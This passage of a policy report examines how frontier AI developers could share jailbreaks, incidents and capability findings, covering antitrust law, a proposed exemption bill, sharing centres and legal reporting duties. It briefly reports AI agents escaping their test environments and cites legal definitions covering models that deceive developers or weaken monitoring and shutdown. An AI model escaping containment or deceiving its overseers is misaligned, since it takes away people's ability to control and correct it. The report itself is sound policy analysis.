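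Distrust alone can prevent cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might keep racing whatever happens. If that suspicion is strong enough, every stable outcome ends in disaster, even when both firms would prefer to stop. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Developers that have never dealt with one another may well start too suspicious to cooperate, which is a reason to begin with low-value exchanges that let each side see how the other behaves.

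#### Employees who change companies

Membership belongs to companies, but an engineer who has read the other members' jailbreaks and then joins a startup takes that knowledge along. Developers compete fiercely for staff. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one specialist from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million. Some employees also take information illegally. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

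Closed mailing lists such as NSP-SEC admitted individuals rather than companies. AI developers could likewise give access to named employees and end it when they leave the company. Former employees would receive no new information but would keep what they had already learned. Jailbreaks are again the easiest case, because a former employee's knowledge of a jailbreak loses most of its value once the developers have fixed it.

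People who move between developers also make cooperation easier. A safety researcher who has worked at two developers knows whom to call at each, and has a reputation at both to protect.

### What works in the developers' favour

Three features of the industry make sharing more likely than the thresholds suggest. The most important may be that an accident at one developer could hurt the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster ends every firm's profits, whichever firm caused it. Smaller accidents could bring new restrictions or frighten customers away from AI in general.

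If so, a warning also benefits its sender. Suppose the sender avoids harm equal to a fraction *h* of the benefit the rival receives. Its net loss from sharing is then *c* − *hb*, so it gains when *h* is greater than *c*/*b*, even if the rival never shares anything in return. In the illustration, *h* would have to exceed 10% for vulnerabilities, 50% for incidents and 60% for capability findings.

The size of *h* is uncertain. The US government's caution in 2026 extended beyond one company. It placed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models for 18 days, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. But a customer who loses confidence in one developer may just move to another, in which case a rival's accident brings in business. Disasters probably hurt the whole industry, while embarrassments hurt mainly the company responsible. The shared-reputation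 argument is therefore strongest for findings about severe harm, which are also the ones developers have most to lose by sharing.

The companies also have enemies in common. Gekker and colleagues list intrusion by foreign states, theft of models, data poisoning and compromised suppliers among the threats all developers face. They estimate that a developer would need at least five years, and government help, to defend itself against the best-funded states. A warning from A about such an attacker helps B without revealing much about A's products. Distillation is a good example. Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part in the FMF's information sharing on distillation, and that American officials put the losses at billions of dollars in profit a year. But members had not discussed countermeasures when Meserole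 testified, so a common enemy is not always enough to make rivals work together on a response.

Finally, the circle of people is small, since few specialists understand both machine learning and computer security, and a handful of companies hold most of the important knowledge. Steel engineers and network engineers relied on similarly small circles, where news of who had been unhelpful travelled fast. But many AI researchers would have to ask their company's lawyers before answering the kind of question a steel engineer could answer on the phone. Gekker and colleagues also say that few established norms govern how the leading developers share information, which suggests that the small circle has not yet produced a habit of sharing like the one in steel.

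### Where the conditions are closest to holding

Information about vulnerabilities meets more of the conditions than the other two kinds of information. Both sides gain from sharing it, some failures to share are discovered, and companies need only expect to deal with each other for a fairly short time. The membership is adequate as long as the recipients are six companies that can all use the warning. The penalty for not sharing is weak, but less enforcement is needed because companies give up so little by sharing.

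Some vulnerabilities are harder to share. A jailbreak that reliably unlocks help with cyberattacks could do great damage if it leaked. If the sender's loss from sharing rose from 1 to 5 in the illustration, the threshold would rise from 0.18 to 0.67. That is still below the threshold for incidents, but high enough that a company might hesitate.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offers a way to tell these cases apart. The framework rates a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Five of the FMF's six members supplied statements supporting the framework, and the FMF is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. A common scale could also help members detect hidden jailbreaks, because they cannot accuse one another of hiding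 a serious one until they agree on what counts as serious. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

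## Antitrust law and safety cooperation

Informal norms get no special treatment under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 covers any agreement that unreasonably restrains trade, and a court can infer an agreement from phone calls and parallel conduct even without a contract. Rival AI developers who coordinate informally through their engineers therefore take much the same legal risk as developers who sign a contract, and they have fewer documents to show what they intended.

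### What US law lets competitors do

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court will not consider evidence that the companies meant well or did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can respond that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible, but they still lose if a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

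Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, looking at what the information is, how recent it is and how few companies are in the market. Future prices and launch plans are the most dangerous to exchange, because a company that knows its rivals' plans can stop competing without agreeing to.

If developer A sends developer B a jailbreak and B fixes its model, both companies still decide for themselves what to sell, when and at what price, so there seems to be little ground for an antitrust complaint. But if A and B agree to hold back their next models for three months, their customers wait longer for a better product than they would under competition. Many other forms of safety cooperation fall between these two. The legal treatments given below are estimates, since no court seems to have ruled on any of these practices in AI.

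| What A and B do | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| A sends B a jailbreak | Rule of reason, with little or no harm to competition |
| A describes an accident during testing | The same, if A leaves out its product plans |
| A says what its next model can do and when it goes on sale | Rule of reason, but risky, because B can adjust its own launch |
| A and B compare lists of suspicious accounts | Probably lawful if each decides alone what to do about them |
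| A and B agree to close the same accounts | A joint refusal to deal, which is sometimes illegal per se |
| A and B agree to delay their releases | A limit on output, possibly illegal per se |

Safety is a weak defence for the joint delay in the last row. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the society's rule against engineers bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this kind of argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. A and B could hardly defend a joint delay by saying that racing is dangerous, even if that is why they agreed to it.

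In the 1950s, American car makers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of also delaying the new devices by agreeing that no company would install them before the others. The companies settled without admitting that they had done so.

EU law draws a similar line. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object is to restrict competition, whatever their effects, and other agreements that have that effect. Companies can justify a restriction that promotes technical progress if it is indispensable to that progress, customers get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition remains. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over talks with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The Commission accepted that car makers may develop technology together,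 but these three had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow its most advanced work, and the heads of the other companies had responded favourably. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

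The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the subscribers' lawyers cite this statement as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. A company that publicly asks whether something is legal can therefore give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

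It is far from clear that several executives who publicly agree with an essay have made an agreement in the legal sense. But losing even a weak case would be expensive, because the subscribers want triple damages. If, hypothetically, 10 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. The subscribers could collect all of it from one defendant.

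### How competition authorities have treated peering

Competition authorities have mostly left peering agreements alone and worried about companies large enough to refuse them. In 1998 WorldCom, which owned the largest internet backbone, tried to buy MCI, which owned another of the largest. American and European authorities feared that the combined company could refuse to peer with smaller rivals, or let its links to them become congested, until the rivals' customers switched to it. They allowed the merger only after MCI agreed to sell its internet business. Two years later they opposed WorldCom's proposed purchase of Sprint, partly for the same reason.

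Competition authorities have been less sympathetic to networks that only object to paying. In 2012 the French authority considered Cogent's complaint that France Télécom wanted to charge it for extra capacity, and held that a network may ask for payment when traffic is very unequal. In 2014 the European Commission closed an investigation of Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica without finding that the companies had tried to shut out transit providers.

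None of these cases treated ordinary peering as a cartel. Two networks that peer agree on what to charge each other, usually nothing, but each still sets its own prices for customers. AI developers that exchange jailbreaks likewise still set their own prices. But the authorities' concern with refusals suggests another risk for AI developers. If the warnings that the FMF's members exchange became necessary to compete safely, a startup the members had excluded would have a plausible complaint.

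### The cybersecurity precedent

American companies were once nervous about warning one another of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, acknowledged that lawyers had been telling companies that sharing such warnings with competitors could be risky. As Just Security recounts, the agencies declared that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that such warnings are technical and reveal little about prices or business plans. The Justice Department had said much the same in 2000 to an electricity research institute that asked about a plan to share information.

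The agencies could promise only how they would read the law, and could not stop a customer or a state government from suing. In December 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, companies do not violate antitrust law when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange certain cybersecurity information or help one another. Just Security concedes that the act may not have changed much about what was legal. But the act made it easier to check whether an action was legal, which matters when an engineer needs a lawyer's permission within the hour.

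The 2015 act does not cover most of the AI risks at issue here, and its future is uncertain. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, after its ten-year term. Congress revived it that November until January 2026, then extended it until 30 September 2026. It remains in force after that date only if Congress has extended it again.

Companies also have less general guidance than before. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included a safe zone for groups with no more than 20% of a market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The six FMF members surely have more than 20% of any market for frontier models, so the safe zone would not have helped them, but their lawyers can no longer rely on the agencies' explanation of how to analyse collaborations outside it.

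The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, a research organisation, and the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott were among those who urged them to address AI security. The agencies do not seem to have issued a replacement by mid-November 2026, when antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance.

### The Schiff-Banks bill

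On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks that companies could work on together:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company one of them controls, steals, distills, develops or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
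- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health or safety.
- AI substantially weakens the ability of its developer, its users or the government to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
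- Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI in a way that creates one of these risks or benefits one of the four countries.

All three kinds of safety information fit on this list. The FMF agreement has no category for incidents, but the bill covers AI's potential to cause these harms "during development, training, testing" as well as after release. OpenAI could therefore have told its rivals in May 2026 that its agents had found a way out of their test environment, because that relates to the fourth risk. The list leaves out less severe problems, so two developers discussing why their chatbots insult people would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

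#### Exchanging information

Two or more companies could exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, about a covered risk if they acted in good faith and exclusively to deal with that risk. "Exclusively" allows an insubstantial part of the action to have other purposes. A company that receives information would lose the protection if it used the information for anything else, or if it lacked reasonable internal controls to prevent that.

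The controls matter most for dangerous-capability findings. If A tells B that a change in training made A's model better at designing viruses, B can share the finding with its safety team and keep it from the people who train its models. This might work in a large company, but in a startup the same few people may do both jobs.

The bill would not allow companies to use such exchanges to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or share price and cost information. Excluding boycotts affects efforts to stop distillation. A and B could compare lists of suspicious accounts, but if they agreed to shut out the same customers, they would probably have to treat that agreement as a joint limit on the use of their models, which the bill subjects to a stricter procedure.

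#### Agreeing to delay

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The public could not obtain the notice under freedom of information law. The companies would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the restriction the same day they send the notice.

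Just Security gives an example of why companies might want to coordinate. An executive order asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Suppose two developers would each allow 90 days, but neither wants to fall two months behind the other. They could both promise 90 days, but under present antitrust law that promise looks like a limit on output.

#### Proof and injunctions

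The exemption would be a defence that companies raise after someone sues them. They would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A company could therefore win and still have to hand over its internal messages and perhaps go through a trial.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case. The court could also stop honest cooperation if the Attorney General showed that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. A long joint pause by American developers might be vulnerable to such a challenge, because a hostile administration could argue that the pause gave Chinese laboratories time to catch up.

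The bill protects companies only from antitrust claims, while the 2015 act also shielded them from some other lawsuits over the sharing itself. An injured customer or angry shareholder could still use a company's frank account of a near miss as evidence.

### Where the exemption stands

The bill's supporters tried to attach it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Bloomberg reported the same thing in mid-September, citing an unnamed source, in a story that Claims Journal carried as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

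Most people had not yet heard of a slowdown then, and the exemption has since become much more controversial. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the final defense package could appear within days and that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chip exports. On 5 December it was still unclear whether the package would include the antitrust exemption.

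### The argument over an exemption

Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for legislation in their Just Security article. Antitrust questions depend heavily on the facts, so a company's lawyers cannot give researchers blanket permission to call their counterparts at rival companies when they find something alarming. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, but an answer often takes months. An existing law reduces the antitrust risk of joint research if the participants notify the government, but it suits formal ventures better than a phone call about a jailbreak. Schnabel's organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors, so the article partly promotes the institute's own work. Felstead also favours clearer law in a 2025 paper on collaboration between frontier laboratories.

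The bill has broad support outside the AI industry, but fewer developers have publicly endorsed it. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists 14 endorsers, and Google is the only frontier AI developer among them.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared this work to airlines helping one another with safety. The comparison fits sharing accident reports, but not agreements to limit output, such as airlines agreeing to fly less. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

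The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted experts about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most took a middle position, and the most common answer was that Congress should not create an antitrust exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert wanted the agencies to answer companies' requests promptly, and pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if the agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon be asked to weigh every other fashionable goal too. The Chamber chose the experts and does not say how many replied, so their informed opinions can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

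The strongest opposition comes from people who distrust the companies' motives. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". Ferguson argued, as a personal opinion, that regulation keeps new competitors out and an exemption then lets the existing ones stop competing. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he does not oppose guidance in general.

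The administration has been equally blunt, as the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse but propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies in the meantime.

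These critics mostly object to a coordinated slowdown. Their argument is much weaker against the exchange of vulnerabilities, which keeps nobody out of the market and leaves every company free to compete as hard as before. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry could apply if only large companies received the warnings, but the bill protects small developers too. Congress could pass the half of the bill that covers information and drop the half that covers delay. The companies still couldn't promise each other those 90 days, but the bill would keep the part that matters most for sharing safety information.

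### Legal fear and commercial interest

Developers that share little safety information may fear antitrust law, or they may prefer to keep what they know to themselves. They have a reason to cite antitrust law in either case, since it sounds better and supports a request for an exemption. Their lawyers' caution could still be genuine. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason for not cooperating more. The article acknowledges that competition and personal rivalry also play a part.

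The FMF members did not even discuss countermeasures to distillation, and Meserole blamed antitrust law. This is the best evidence that legal fear hinders cooperation. Commercial interest does not explain the failure well, although closing suspicious accounts does lose a company some paying customers. The members and their lawyers also spent a year negotiating the FMF agreement, which suggests that legal caution slows cooperation.

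However, antitrust law evidently leaves room for cooperation between rivals if they want it enough. Under the same law, network engineers were exchanging attack information in closed groups more than ten years before the 2014 statement, and steel engineers gave technical help to direct competitors without an exemption. The FMF's members announced their agreement three months after the agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, even though the withdrawal had made the law less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models a few months later.

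Disclosures that antitrust law does not restrict provide a better test. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that publishes an account of its own near miss, or sends one to the government, has little to fear from it. If antitrust were the main obstacle, companies should be much more open with governments than with one another. Wang and colleagues found the reverse in companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the government about their cryptographic findings, but the result still suggests that something besides antitrust was keeping companies quiet, perhaps fear of regulation or embarrassment.

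Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's written promises to share information far above OpenAI's, although both companies work under the same antitrust law. Their lawyers may interpret that law differently, but a gap that wide probably has more to do with what each company was willing to promise than with the law.

The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of cooperation. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to joint delays and joint action against distillation, because these look like restraints of trade. It is a minor obstacle to sharing jailbreaks, which the FMF's members already do. For incidents and dangerous-capability findings, the larger problem seems to be the companies' own interest in keeping embarrassing accidents and valuable new capabilities to themselves.

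An exemption or clear guidance would be a better test than any of this evidence of whether fear of antitrust law has been holding developers back. If it has, they should start telling one another about near misses within months of getting legal protection. If they cooperate against distillation but still don't share information about their accidents, then something other than the law was stopping them.

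## Standards bodies and legal duties to report

Informal norms work worst for near misses, because a developer can hide one permanently and gains little by admitting it. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants also had reasons to keep quiet about their problems, and each industry now has a formal body that collects and shares warnings. In all three industries, the government either requested the body or supported it.

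### The banks' sharing centre

In 1998 a presidential directive asked the American industries that run essential services to set up centres for exchanging warnings. Financial companies opened theirs, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), the next year. A bank under attack sends the centre technical details, such as the addresses of the attacking machines, and can withhold its name. Analysts check the details and pass them to the other members, with a Traffic Light label that limits who may see them. The centre now has roughly 5,000 members, which pay fees according to their size.

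The centre's best-known test came in 2012 and 2013, when hackers repeatedly flooded American banks' websites with traffic. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on 46 financial companies. Banks attacked early used the centre to tell others what the attacks looked like and which defences had worked. Many websites still went down, and nobody knows how much damage the warnings prevented.

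FS-ISAC provides trusted membership, and anonymity helps with mutual gain because banks risk less by speaking up. But anonymity also makes it harder for members to see who never contributes. Anonymity would protect AI developers much less. An unsigned report to 5,000 banks could come from almost any of them, but in a group of six, each recipient would have only five possible senders to consider, and the technical details would often identify the right one.

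### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

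1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name.
3. NASA alerts the FAA or a manufacturer to urgent hazards, and adds a selection of the reports to a database that anyone can search.
4. If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for a reporter who wrote to NASA within 10 days.

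The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a reporter cannot use it within five years of an earlier violation.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that many people will describe their own errors if the recipient cannot punish them. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can't be used to measure how often a mistake happens. Flying has also become safer for many other reasons, so the improvement can't be credited to reporting alone.

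The system benefits both sides, since the reporter gets something immediately, and it partly solves the problem of trust by having a neutral party receive the reports. It also has an unusual sanction, because the FAA punishes pilots who stayed silent if it catches them. This works only because the FAA does catch and punish people. A promise of leniency gives little reason to report to an AI developer that faces hardly any penalties.

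The waiver also protects individuals rather than airlines. An equivalent for AI would let a researcher at OpenAI or Google report a near miss without asking the company, though the company might regard the report as a leak.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities spends weeks inspecting each plant. INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5, and the utilities' chief executives hear one another's results at a private meeting. It also analyses faults and near misses and tells every plant what to check.

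Several things give INPO's grades force. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. Federal law also requires each owner to help pay for an accident at anyone's reactor, up to a limit of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns, so utilities have a financial reason to warn each other.

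Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how much INPO relied on the regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that management was to blame, and the top executives left.

INPO's chief executive testified in 2010 that a typical plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now usually had none. INPO can't account for all of that drop, because the NRC was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Its reviews also didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid.

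INPO comes closest of the three to supplying all five conditions. Inspections detect breaches, the insurer and the regulator provide sanctions, every operator belongs, and operators will keep dealing with one another because their plants run for decades. But mutual gain came easily because American utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by sharing lessons with one in Ohio. No institute can create that lack of competition among AI developers.

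The public also sees little of INPO's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO's reports secret under a rule meant partly to keep companies sharing information voluntarily.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to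 launch the body by early 2027.

The model for the planned authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the business because US law obliges nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The planned authority has neither compulsory membership nor a federal supervisor, so a developer that disliked an auditor's findings could presumably leave. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

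The companies had wanted federal oversight. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, says the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

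Under the current plan, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

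The reporting rules could fill a gap, since the Frontier Model Forum agreement has no category for incidents. But if the reports went only to the authority's staff, rival developers would be no better informed than before. Auditors might help more. Informal norms provide no way to detect a near miss that outsiders would never hear about, but an auditor with access to a company's internal incident records could find one.

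The authority does not seem to have launched by 5 December 2026, and almost all reports of its plans date from September. The companies were then considering several well-known people to lead it, including the former White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, but had not yet approached all of them.

The White House accord of 29 September committed six companies to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Meta and Nvidia are among the signatories (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so auditing now has support beyond the three founders. But the accord is voluntary, and President Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,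 welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

#### Who would write the rules

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest developers writing them. According to 李, some people in the industry share his concern and fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers.

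Gomez has an interest here, because Cohere came last when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and tougher standards would probably burden it more than most. The worry is still reasonable. An audit with a fixed price is a much bigger burden for a startup than for Google. And once people have downloaded copies of an open-weight model, its developer could not follow a rule that assumes it can monitor how people use the model or withdraw it.

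The plan partly addresses this by having the authority evaluate only models above a certain level of capability, so a small company would face no audits until its models reached that level. The organisers do not expect Meta or most open-weight developers to qualify in the first round. Hassabis also argues that most of the money has to come from industry, because the testing needs expensive specialists and computers.

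This answers the complaint about costs but not the one about control, because developers outside the first round would have no obvious say in rules that might bind them a year later, and the founders would set the threshold. FINRA faces a similar tension between large and small brokers, and reserves some board seats for small firms. The authority's organisers could reserve seats for open-weight developers, but had not settled how membership would work.

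In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under the White House's control. Independence from the companies also matters, and an authority that three developers design, fund and staff would have to demonstrate it. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, telling The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

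### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, similar to the banks' centre. Existing centres each serve one industry, such as finance or energy, and this would be the first for a technology. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a federal cybersecurity official said in February 2026 that a draft memo was circulating among government agencies but that there was no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes the same official describing an "ongoing policy dialogue".

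The government's main aim is to get warnings about AI-related attacks to banks, power companies and other essential services. A developer's report of a new automated attack would suit a centre with that aim well, but an account of agents escaping during an internal test might not.

Gekker and colleagues propose an information-sharing centre that is closer to what developers need from one another. It would accept reports of near misses as well as attacks, in a standard format, and remove details that reveal how a company's models work. Members would pay fees and have different levels of access, and a legal safe harbour would protect reports made in good faith. Unlike a network of engineers who phone one another, the centre would hold every member's unrepaired weaknesses in one place, which Gekker and colleagues warn would make it a target for hackers.

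IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres rather than creating a new one. This is in IT-ISAC's own interest, but the number of new centres and proposals is growing. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a separate body that already uses the name AI-ISAC. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre.

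In July 2026 the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that officials had not said which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that the government oversold the clearinghouse but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

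An engineer with an alarming finding could soon have half a dozen places to send it and no clear idea which would act. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the new task force does not include the federal cybersecurity agency that has worked on the sharing centre. Its absence suggests the centre may not open soon.

The legal basis is no firmer. The administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under the 2015 information-sharing act, according to CNAS (2026). That act was again close to expiring in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) described the task force discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks.

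### Legal duties to report

Three sets of rules now require, or soon will require, frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to a government.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same as California's | A "serious incident" |
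| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Broadly as in California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

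California's law defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. The law reserves this term for risks such as a model's part in a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
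- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

This wording helps explain why California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were being tested on their hacking abilities when they escaped.

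The EU's definition is broader in some ways. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of essential infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An official code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds serious breaches of a model's cybersecurity. The code allows two days for a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

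None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the warning signs it saw in late May 2026, when there was no victim and no known breach.

#### What a rival would learn

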